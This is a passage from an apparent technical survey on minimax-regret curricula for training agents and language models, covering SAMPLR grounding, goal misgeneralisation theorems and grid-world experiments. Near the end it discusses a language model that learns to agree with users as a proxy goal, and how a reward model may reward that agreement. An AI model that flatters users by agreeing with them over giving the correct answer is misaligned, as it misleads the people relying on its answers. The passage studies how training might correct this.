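SAMPLR improves performance on icy tracks without reducing it on realistic ones. PLR⊥'s regret-maximising curriculum unexpectedly showed the agent too little ice, probably because higher returns are possible on dry tracks and so regret can be larger there. A developer therefore can't assume that selecting for regret will over-represent difficult cases.

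For a single prompt, the hidden fact affects only the final score, and Jiang and colleagues note that SAMPLR then reduces to naive grounding. The generator may choose the text x, but the hidden fact z must follow its true distribution among people who would send that text. The score of response y becomes

r(x, y) = Σ_z P(z|x) · r(x, y, z).

Applying this requires P(z|x) for prompts that the generator has just written. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who ask about date formats use program 1. If the generator adds "in a macro" to the prompt, the share might fall to 40 per cent, and the best single-program response would change. Past conversations cannot provide the new share if nobody has sent the new prompt. An ordinary reward model does not need an explicit P(z|x) because it implicitly uses the mix of people who labelled its data, who may differ from the users.

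In a longer conversation, SAMPLR would require a simulated user whose hidden facts can be resampled after each message, consistent with what the user has already said. A developer can easily restart a conversation from any point, so the second simulator is less of an obstacle than the missing probabilities. Grounding corrects what the solver learns from the chosen prompts, but it does not prevent stagnation. As Beukman and colleagues point out, the generator can still put all its weight on levels with irreducible regret.

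### Evidence in favour of minimax regret

The best argument for the worst-case objective concerns failures that are rare in training but common in use. A mouse that always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. It then navigates new mazes well but goes to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the policy keeps its skills in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal, the proxy goal.

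Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly on the true goal there. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment. Let C be a loss that some proxy-optimal policy exceeds on every distinguishing level. Their first theorem covers training that maximizes the average score. If training stops within ε of the best average and α ≤ ε, the resulting policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere and lose more than βC on average in deployment. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same mouse loses more than 0.5 on average there.

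Their second theorem covers minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best under any distribution of levels in the set. This follows because the minimum worst-case regret is zero when the policy can see the whole level, so the policy's regret is at most ε on every level and therefore on average.

The two theorems use the same ε, but the second requires far more of training. Ordinary training could also achieve an average regret of ε on the distinguishing levels, but only by reducing average regret over all training levels to αε. In practice, the adversary helps by making rare failures frequent enough in training for the agent to correct them.

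Irreducible regret also weakens this guarantee. An appendix shows that when the policy cannot see the whole level, the possible loss grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the minimax regret over all levels minus the lowest regret any policy can reach on the levels met in use. If the set includes the ambiguous prompt but only clear prompts appear in use, g is 0.5. The theorem then permits a loss of 0.5 on clear prompts, so the policy can still stagnate.

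### Rare levels in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, plus baselines at 0 and 1, and tested them on distinguishing levels. In one environment the proxy goal was to reach the corner, and in another it was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key made sense, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests.

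Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training in the corner and chest environments, or about 1 per cent in the dish environment. In the corner environment, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of training, and some of the methods worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

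Performance was worse when the algorithm had to estimate regret. In the chest environment, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it estimated regret from the best return so far. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. Regret-based selection also failed when α was zero, unless ACCEL's edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

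These experiments show that selecting for regret can correct a wrong goal, provided that a few informative levels exist and the algorithm detects their regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange in a maze, where a program checks whether the mouse reached the cheese.

### Whether the result extends to language models

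A comparable proxy goal for a language model is agreeing with the user. If users who suggest an answer are nearly always right in training, agreement scores almost as well as correctness. Prompts in which the user is wrong distinguish the two. Minimax regret helps only if the generator can write such prompts, the correct response scores higher than agreement, and the regret estimate detects that a better response exists.

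The second condition is the most doubtful when a reward model gives the score. If its training data also contained few mistaken users, the reward model may have learned to favour agreement. A solver that agrees with everyone then has no regret under that model, so even a perfect regret-maximising generator would not be rewarded for writing prompts with mistaken users.

To illustrate the third condition, suppose 10 of 10,000 pass-or-fail prompts contain a wrong suggestion from the user. The solver answers correctly 10 per cent of the time on those and 98 per cent of the time on the rest. With six responses per prompt, the average best-minus-mean estimate is 0.37 on the 10 prompts and 0.02 on the others. Sampling in proportion to these estimates raises the 10 prompts' share of training from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. But if the solver never contradicts the user, their estimate is zero and training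 no longer includes them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only grid worlds, and none of the language-model experiments in earlier sections varies the share of distinguishing prompts. This would be straightforward to test with arithmetic problems. An experimenter could add a suggested answer to each training problem, make it wrong in a share α of cases, and compare random selection with selection by regret at several values of α. Every test problem would contain a wrong suggestion. Scoring one set of runs with a checker and another with a reward model would show whether any benefit of selecting by regret remains when the scorer can make the same mistake as the solver.

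### When the real prompts are partly known

A developer with an existing product has records of past conversations that show what many users ask, and so is not choosing under complete ignorance. Minimax regret does not use these records, while a developer who trains only on them assumes that future prompts will have the same distribution. Beukman and colleagues mention an intermediate approach, which uses a small sample from the distribution of interest to guide the generator.

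A simple calculation gives one way to set the balance. Suppose a share 1 − κ of future prompts will resemble the records and a share κ could be anything in the generator's set. The highest average regret that a solver could then have is

(1 − κ) · (average regret on recorded prompts) + κ · (largest regret on any prompt).

Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary training, and κ = 1 gives minimax regret. Suppose one solver has an average regret of 0.10 and a largest regret of 0.90, while another has an average of 0.20 and a largest of 0.50. The first has the lower total only if κ is below 0.2. A developer who expects 5 per cent of prompts to be unfamiliar should therefore choose the first, unless the rare failures are much more harmful than their scores indicate.

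This mixed objective also prevents stagnation on the recorded prompts. In the date-format example, the largest regret cannot fall below 0.5. But if the clear prompt is recorded, reducing its regret from 0.3 still lowers the total, so the solver continues to learn from it. In practice, 1 − κ is the share of each training batch to reserve for recorded prompts.

The right κ is uncertain, but a developer can estimate it roughly by checking how many of this month's prompts have no close match in earlier months. This estimate will be too low if the product is about to reach a new group of users. Records can also supply some of the probabilities that grounding needs, because users often reveal a hidden fact when they correct a response, for example by replying that they meant the other program.
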